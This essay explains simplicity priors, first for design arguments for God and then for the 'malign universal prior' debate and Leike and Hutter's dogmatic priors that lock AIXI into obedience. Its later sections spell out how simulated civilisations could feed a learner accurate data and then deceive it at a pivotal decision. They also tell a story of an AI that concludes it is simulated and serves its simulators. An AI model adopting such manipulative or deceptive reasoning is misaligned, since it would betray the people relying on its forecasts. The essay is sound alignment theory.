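Philosophers of religion argued about how simple a designer is long before anyone measured simplicity in bits. Richard Swinburne holds that God is a simple hypothesis because God's power, knowledge and goodness have no limits. He compares this with physics, where an infinite velocity is a simpler hypothesis than a particular finite one. As Ostrowick explains, Swinburne thinks that explanation stops at God, though God does not exist by logical necessity. Swinburne argues that we should accept this stopping point because it is simpler than a complicated universe that exists for no reason.

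Richard Dawkins argues the opposite. Page puts the argument into three lines, which Dawkins accepted in an email:

1. A more complex world is less probable than a simpler one.
2. A world with God is more complex than a world without God.
3. Therefore a world with God is less probable than a world without God.

For a universal learner, the second line is true of the deist's God, because that hypothesis keeps the same laws and adds $c$ bits to their description. It would be false of a God whose goal was short to describe but implied laws that were long to describe, if the goal could not be stated without the agent.

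Page also doubts the second line because a whole can be simpler than its parts. The set of all natural numbers has a very short description, although nearly every number in it is too long to write down. In the same way, God might know infinitely many complicated things and still be simple. This is a good reply to anyone who measures a mind's complexity by how much it knows, but it does not cover literal omniscience, which would include knowing which programs halt. Even a reflective oracle does not supply that knowledge.

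In the essay *Occam's Razor*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares two explanations of lightning: Maxwell's equations, which are the laws of electricity and magnetism, and "Thor is angry". It is far easier to write a program that simulates the equations than one that simulates an emotional mind like Thor's, yet the Thor explanation sounds simpler to most people. Yudkowsky thinks anger seems simple only because our brains already contain the machinery for it.

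This argument is convincing for Thor, whose temper resembles a person's, but it doesn't show that every mind is complex. Critics reply that AIXI is very easy to specify. Its definition fits on one line, so anyone who accepts Maxwell's equations as simple should find it hard to deny that AIXI is simple too. The critics add that economists often describe people as ideal rational agents because such agents are simpler than real people.

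The same exchange also exposed a weakness in the theist's case. Omniscience and omnipotence may be simple, but moral perfection seems as complex as a human mind. A defender can answer that morality might follow from a short principle, as the complicated shapes of a fractal follow from its formula. For example, a good being might be one that satisfies the preferences of all agents. A program would then have to recognise agents and work out what they prefer, and no one knows a short way to do either. One suggestion was to simulate the universe until an artificial intelligence had taken it over, then ask it which things are agents. Opponents pointed out that the program would still have to specify where in the simulation to put the question and how to read the answer.

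Both sides are right about different parts of the hypothesis. Swinburne is right that unlimited power and knowledge take fewer bits to specify than limited power and knowledge, because the program has to state each limit. But most of the bits go to specifying goodness, which Swinburne needs because without it he has no reason to expect a universe like ours.

Ostrowick concludes that the appeal to simplicity cannot give God a definite prior probability. That rules out any argument that God is more likely to exist than not, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that the universe is evidence for God, which doesn't depend on the prior. The universe is evidence for God if God's existence would make it less surprising, but Ostrowick finds no good reason to think that it would.

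### Sober's objection

The philosopher Elliott Sober develops this second problem, arguing that the claim that a designer made something predicts nothing until we add what the designer wanted and was able to do. For example, someone who cites the eye as evidence of design assumes that the designer wanted creatures to see, while someone who cites a clumsy organ as evidence against design assumes that the designer wanted efficient organs. Sober asks for evidence about the designer's aims that doesn't come from the organ itself.

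Giving the designer whatever aims fit the evidence doesn't solve the problem. In another of Sober's examples, you hear a rumbling in the attic and suggest that gremlins are bowling up there. Your hypothesis predicts the noise perfectly, since bowling gremlins would make exactly that sound, but it is still a bad hypothesis. A universal learner would reject it because of its length.

The learner does have an answer to the demand for aims, because it can average over all of them. Each goal $u$ has the weight $2^{-K(u)}$, so a designer with unknown aims gives the data $x$ a definite probability,

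$$\sum_u 2^{-K(u)}\,\pi_u(x),$$

where $\pi_u(x)$ is the probability of the data if the designer has goal $u$. But if only one 400-bit goal leads to our laws, the average gives those laws a probability of about $2^{-400}$. The 400 bits that we saved by not stating the goal come back as surprise. We can also leave the aims out altogether and treat the designer as one of Kusum's partial models. A model that never makes a prediction leaves all the learner's own forecasts in place, so it gains nothing.

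Critics of Sober reply that we could recognise a machine on another planet without knowing what its makers wanted. Suppose a radio telescope picks up a thousand bits that encode the prime numbers in order. Describing the signal as fair coin flips takes 1,000 bits, while a program that lists primes might take 60. Adding a sender who wants to transmit primes brings the program to 90 bits, which is far shorter than the coin-flip description but 30 bits longer than the bare rule, which predicts the same signal. We would still infer a sender, because no known process in a star produces primes, whereas evolution can produce creatures that do. Sober requires this kind of evidence from outside the signal, and we have plenty of it about watchmakers but none about makers of the laws of nature.

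Ostrowick uses the same point against a common defence of theism. Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by saying that we cannot know God's intentions, so we cannot tell what purpose some terrible suffering may serve. But if we cannot know God's intentions, we also cannot say that God would have wanted an orderly universe. For the learner, the hypothesis of a God with unknown aims therefore makes neither the suffering more surprising nor the order less surprising.

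### A universal machine with designers built in

All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Page reports a more basic objection from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that complexity has no meaning independent of the laws of physics. If God wrote those laws, then God also decided how complex everything is, including God. Page finds the argument persuasive and says it made him less confident that the laws of nature are simple. He also suggests that a God who existed necessarily would have no complexity, because specifying such a God would take no information. A programmer could get the same result by building a description of God into the universal machine.

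A small change to an ordinary machine shows the effect. Suppose the first bit of every program is a switch. If it is 1, the new machine runs the rest as an ordinary program. If it is 0, the machine treats the rest as a designer's goal, which can be a set of laws, and runs the world that best satisfies it. The 600-bit laws now take 601 bits with or without a designer. The odds against the deist's God, which were a billion to one, are now even, and no observation will ever change them.

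If ordinary programs instead have to begin with a particular string of 41 bits, the designer hypothesis gains a 40-bit advantage, which makes the odds in its favour about a trillion to one. This machine is still universal, and the learner's guarantees are weaker by 41 bits of surprise over its whole life, which is negligible for a long record. When the goal is simply a set of laws, the machine does exactly the same thing after a 0 as after the longer string, so the trillion-to-one odds come from the engineer's choice of starting strings.

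The choice of universal machine can do more harm to a learner that acts than to one that only predicts. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no invariance theorem is known for AIXI. Suppose the machine gives a very short program to a world whose designer ends all reward the first time AIXI acts on a Saturday. AIXI might then rest every Saturday and never discover that this hypothesis is false.

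Ebtekar and colleagues suggest making such assumptions explicit by having everyone agree on one minimal machine as a common reference and move their preferred programming language into their own background knowledge. Someone who wanted a one-bit designer would have to list the code for it there, where others could object to it. This would expose the 41-bit switch. It would not settle whether the deist's designer takes ten bits or thirty, because two equally minimal machines could easily differ by that much. The odds against the designer would be a thousand to one at ten bits and a billion to one at thirty.

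## Hypotheses in which an agent chooses what the learner sees

An agent could choose the learner's observations, rather than the laws behind them, to influence what the learner does. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that hypotheses with such agents carry much of the universal prior's weight, and probably most of it when someone uses the prior to make an important decision. He called the prior "malign" because these agents would have their own aims. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu explains the argument at greater length and tries to quantify it.

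### Agents that evolve inside a program

Suppose a learner has to predict the next image from a camera. The correct hypothesis contains the laws of physics and a bridge rule that picks out this camera. A rival hypothesis is a program that contains the laws of a simpler universe, such as the Game of Life, and a rule for reading bits from it, such as "report this cell every million steps". The program doesn't describe living things, but if it runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in the simulated universe, spread through it and work out its laws.

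These beings might notice that their laws would make a very short program. Anyone in another universe who uses the universal prior would then give their universe a high weight. If they want influence over other universes, Christiano suggests that they could do the following:

1. Study other universes to find important decisions that depend on the universal prior.
2. Work out which parts of their own universe a short program would be likely to read, and write there what the decision-maker's sensors will record.
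3. Keep this record accurate until an important decision, then change it to get the outcome they want.

Until the third step, the program predicts the camera correctly and keeps its weight. Xu argues that the later deception needs no instruction of its own, because the program's inhabitants decide to deceive, and their decision follows from the laws and the starting conditions. The deception therefore doesn't make the program longer, unlike a rule that physics changes when a towel covers the camera, which takes extra bits to state.

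### Counting the bits

Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have fitted the Game of Life into six bytes in one language, and Xu counts only about four of these as real information. Xu adds eight bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and two for the reading rule, and rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu considers a full range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. If only one such civilisation in a thousand would try to influence the prior, that adds ten bits.

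Most of these figures are guesses. Nobody has found a pattern of 64 cells that leads to intelligent life. Xu's evidence is that a pattern of ten cells can grow forever, and that in a related game a pattern of twelve cells can copy itself. The six-byte program is also written in the most favourable language, and the same game takes 32, 39 or 96 bytes in others.

A short program is useless unless it also matches the learner's data, and the manipulators have many possible learners to imitate. Their advantage is that they can ignore sequences that nobody uses for an important decision, such as the temperature at some point inside a star. Suppose that sequences used for important decisions have a fraction $2^{-s}$ of the prior's total weight. By imitating only these, in proportion to their weights, the manipulators make each of them $2^s$ times more probable than it was. If the honest hypothesis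 takes $H$ bits, and the manipulators' universe, reading rule and motive take $m$ bits, the manipulators' total is

$$m+H-s.$$

The manipulators are ahead of the honest hypothesis if $s$ is greater than $m$. Take $m=138$ from the estimates above, and suppose $H=1{,}000$. If $s$ is 300, the manipulators' total is 838 bits, and they are 162 bits ahead. If $s$ is 40, their total is 1,098 bits, and they are 98 bits behind.

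Xu gives two estimates that bear on $s$. The first is that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits the manipulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important, which together give 30 to 40 bits. The second is that the facts that identify the decision contain at least a megabyte of raw information, or about eight million bits. The second figure is far too high unless honest physics also takes millions of bits, because the honest hypothesis is itself part of the weight on important decisions, so $s$ cannot be greater than $H$. The first is probably too low, because it leaves out the bits that the manipulators do not need because they don't have to locate one camera in a whole universe. There could be hundreds of these.

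### Agents that need no physics

Christiano's agents have to evolve, but a reflective universal learner can also consider programs that contain an ideal agent from the start. Such a program can make the agent's choices the learner's observations, so the agent doesn't have to guess where its output goes. It can also look up the learner's forecasts instead of estimating them. On the invented figures used earlier, this agent takes 350 bits, compared with 138 for an evolved civilisation. Agents included from the start would therefore matter most if simple physics rarely produces intelligent life.

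However, hypotheses in which no agent chooses what the learner sees can use the same code. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) points out that a program with a built-in description of intelligence can use that description to find the right camera in the real universe. This should be simpler than adding a second universe whose inhabitants find the camera.

Critics of Christiano had argued that, for an ordinary learner, a program could restrict the universal prior to sequences that matter for important decisions, and so save the same $s$ bits without containing an agent that might later deceive the learner. Christiano answered that describing the universal prior inside a program usually takes more bits than describing a simple universe. This answer seems much weaker for a reflective learner, because any program can look up that learner's forecasts instead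 of describing the prior. The program without an agent would still have to define an important decision, whereas an agent that wants influence can work out from its goal which decisions matter. Nobody has calculated which of the two programs is shorter.

### Guessing how the output is read

The inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot see which part of it the program reads. Critics illustrate the problem with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Its rules for writing output can be independent of its rules for running the universe, and for every machine that writes 1 in some situation, an equally short one writes 0. If there are 80 such situations, and the machine can write 1, 0 or nothing in each, the inhabitants face $3^{80}$ equally likely rules. Their chance of guessing the right one is about one in $2^{127}$. A place that looks special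 to them is no more likely than any other to affect the output.

Christiano replied that the manipulators don't have to know the rule. If a machine swaps the zeros and ones, its output conflicts with the camera data from the start, so the learner discards it. A wrong guess therefore reduces the manipulators' weight but never sends the opposite of their message.

The honest hypothesis has a similar difficulty, because the camera's data may exist only as magnetised spots on a hard disk on a moving planet. The manipulators can write their record in many places and formats that a short program can read easily. They only have to make it easier to read than the data from a camera whose makers never considered the question. This is a good reply if the manipulators put in the effort, but critics doubt that they would. Beings who think their universe is running because its output matches somebody's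 data have a strong reason not to change anything, since one mismatch could end the simulation.

### Rivals and limited computers

Civilisations may want opposite things, and their efforts might then cancel out. Xu replies that a single civilisation may dominate, because one whose universe takes 20 fewer bits to describe has about a million times the weight. If a hundred civilisations had equal weight, each could try to manipulate the learner with 1% probability. Each would then lose less than seven bits and get a hundredth of the gains on average. Wyeth thinks such coordination could be hard, because civilisations in computable universes cannot calculate the universal prior, which makes it difficult for them to reason about one another.

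The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, thinks this limit may defeat the whole argument. A computable civilisation cannot simulate anyone who uses the universal prior. It can only simulate people who use some practical substitute, which would probably penalise slow programs, including one that has to run an entire universe before it predicts anything. The manipulators therefore cannot work out how to use their influence over the universal prior. They can study the substitute, but they have little influence over it because their universe is slow to run.

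One reply in the discussion of nostalgebraist's essay is that manipulation rarely requires a full simulation. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess what will impress the government without fully simulating the government and the other nine experts.

A reflective oracle would let the manipulators refer to the learner exactly, but if they try to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, its answer becomes random, as it does for the liar program. If they try to do what it predicts, many answers may be consistent, and nothing ensures that the oracle gives the one they want. Participants in the same discussion disagreed about how much information could get through. One observed that if only two of $2^{100}$ possible actions are consistent, the oracle's answer still conveys 99 bits.

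### One false forecast

In a review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth argued that enough data would remove the manipulators, because a program that keeps making false forecasts must lose its influence in any computable world. Suppose the manipulators start with the 162-bit lead calculated above and give the actual outcome a probability of 10% whenever the honest hypothesis gives it 100%. Each such forecast would shrink their lead by 3.3 bits, so they would lose it after about 49 forecasts.

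However, the error bound limits only the total error, and the manipulators can choose when the errors occur. They could predict accurately for years and then use their whole lead on one false forecast. The learner would give the truth a probability of about one in $2^{162}$, and would discard the manipulators' program as soon as it saw the truth. Its 162 bits of surprise would be well within the 1,000 bits that dominance allows. But if the forecast was that a dangerous reactor was safe to switch on, the learner would correct its error only after the reactor had been switched on.

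Christiano therefore replied to Wentworth that the danger requires important decisions that get no timely feedback, and manipulators who can recognise those decisions. He also thought the problem was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. Wentworth had noted that the guarantee can also fail when the world depends on the learner's own forecasts, as when an opponent does the opposite of what the learner predicts.

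### Simulators without a universal prior

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that Solomonoff induction contributes little to the case for malignity and that a more general argument can replace it. Kosoy's review of Xu's essay reaches a similar conclusion through a story in which a being of godlike intelligence wakes up without memories in a chalk circle, surrounded by wizards who beg it to save their world. It soon learns the laws of that world, but they don't explain why it sees the world from its own position and not from a milkmaid's. The being then reasons that many civilisations in simple universes would want to influence someone so powerful, and so would simulate exactly this point of view. It concludes that it is in a simulation and tries to please the simulators.

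According to Kosoy, any learner can reason like this if it prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses are about its own observations, and it can work out what the simulators would want. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy proposes the name "metacosmology" for the study needed to meet the last condition, which would examine which simple laws produce intelligent life, what the resulting minds want, and what resources they have. The findings would give probabilities for different kinds of simulator, which could replace some of Xu's guesses. They might also help someone build an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, though Kosoy expects this to be very difficult. Kosoy also warns that this knowledge might expose people to blackmail by potential simulators.

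The theory in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* has no bridge rule, so manipulators can no longer gain from a shorter one if the learner uses this theory. Kosoy expects some malign hypotheses to remain, but without an enormous advantage. A learner could then protect itself by stopping to ask a person whenever its plausible hypotheses disagree. Christiano doubted that removing the bridge rule would be enough for this, since the learner would consider the honest hypothesis plausible only if it were within about 30 bits of the manipulators' hypotheses.

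### Predictoria and Adversaria

Wyeth used to reject the argument, reasoning that a universal learner that believes it is in a simulation may be right. Wyeth partly changed this view in 2025, for a reason close to Bensinger's criticism. A universal learner doesn't expect to be running on a computer, so it may find its own position in the world more surprising than it should, and prefer a hypothesis in which somebody chose that position.

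Wyeth calls the learner's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. In Wei Dai's version, which Wyeth quotes, both universes have the same laws, and a civilisation in Adversaria runs a trillion copies of Predictoria with small interventions. If each copy takes about as many bits to specify as the original, the copies together have about a trillion times the original's weight, an advantage of about 40 bits.

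Wyeth answers that the civilisation would intervene only at pivotal moments, and that such moments have short descriptions. Only about a million moments can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so among the first billion moments at most about one in a thousand can be pivotal in this sense. Pivotal moments become rarer as time passes, and the learner eventually learns that nobody is intervening. It might still give weight to the possibility of interventions for many years, especially around important events.

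Adversaria must also be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power, and contain beings who care a great deal about other universes. Wyeth compares Christiano's argument to the reasoning that a thinking being is so unlikely that another thinking being must have created it. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. This seems reasonable, since the argument establishes that manipulators are possible but includes no reliable estimate showing that $s$ is greater than $m$.

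### A prior that punishes disobedience

A hypothesis in which a manipulator chooses what the learner sees loses weight when it predicts an observation wrongly. If the manipulator threatens to punish disobedience, the threat is never tested while the learner obeys, so it can't count against the hypothesis. An example is the designer who ends all reward if AIXI acts on a Saturday. Leike and Hutter prove that a threat of this kind can control AIXI indefinitely, and their proof doesn't require anyone to be making the threat.

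Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is the discounted average of its expected future rewards, which also lies between 0 and 1. The theorem states that for any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ with the following property. If the agent has followed $\pi$ so far, and $\xi$ gives continuing with $\pi$ a value above $\varepsilon$, then the next action of $\pi$ is the only optimal one for an AIXI that uses $\xi'$.

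The proof uses an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, the reward is zero forever. The new mixture, which Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The mixture of $\nu$ and $\xi$ still gives positive weight to every hypothesis in $\xi$, so it is universal. While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so their weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, however long the history. Disobeying is worth nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so on average it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Obeying is worth more than $\varepsilon$.

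### Two buttons

Suppose AIXI can press a left button, which always gives a reward of 0.1, or a right button, which always gives a reward of 1. The policy $\pi$ is to press left every time, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Suppose AIXI has pressed left often enough to expect a reward of 0.1 from it.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing right ends all reward | 95.2% | 0.1 | 0 |
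| The original mixture | 4.8% | 0.1 | at most 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.1 | at most 0.048 |

AIXI presses left forever and gets a tenth of the reward it could. Pressing right once would give a reward of 1 and refute the first hypothesis, but AIXI never does it. The threat fails to deter AIXI only if pressing left gives very little reward. If the reward for left were 0.04 and the expected reward for right under the original mixture were nearly 1, AIXI would press right and discover its mistake.

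This prior would hardly affect a learner that only predicts. Every hypothesis in the original mixture keeps one fortieth of its weight, which is equivalent to adding 5.3 bits to its length. A predictor that used the dogmatic prior would therefore accumulate at most 5.3 more bits of surprise in total than one that used the original mixture. If it watched somebody else use the buttons, it would drop the false hypothesis the first time that person pressed right.

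### Predicting and acting

A predictor can use data to correct itself wherever its hypotheses disagree, but a learner that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, but not, in general, the value of the actions it avoids.

In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth (2026) connects this result with malign priors. A malign hypothesis with too much initial weight could discourage AIXI from exploring and leave it permanently with a false belief about how it earns rewards. Manipulators would need much less effort to threaten an acting learner than to deceive a predictor, because an obedient learner never tests the threat.

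Always pressing left does not count as a mistake under the standard definitions of good behaviour. One such definition, Legg-Hutter intelligence, is a policy's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score under its own prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum under another. A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard in the class of all computable environments, including one that does nothing.

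Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration, so that the agent sometimes tries actions that look bad. If the threat were false, an agent that occasionally pressed the right button would soon learn this. But if the threat were true, the agent would lose all its future reward by pressing the button, and it could not tell from its earlier observations which was the case.
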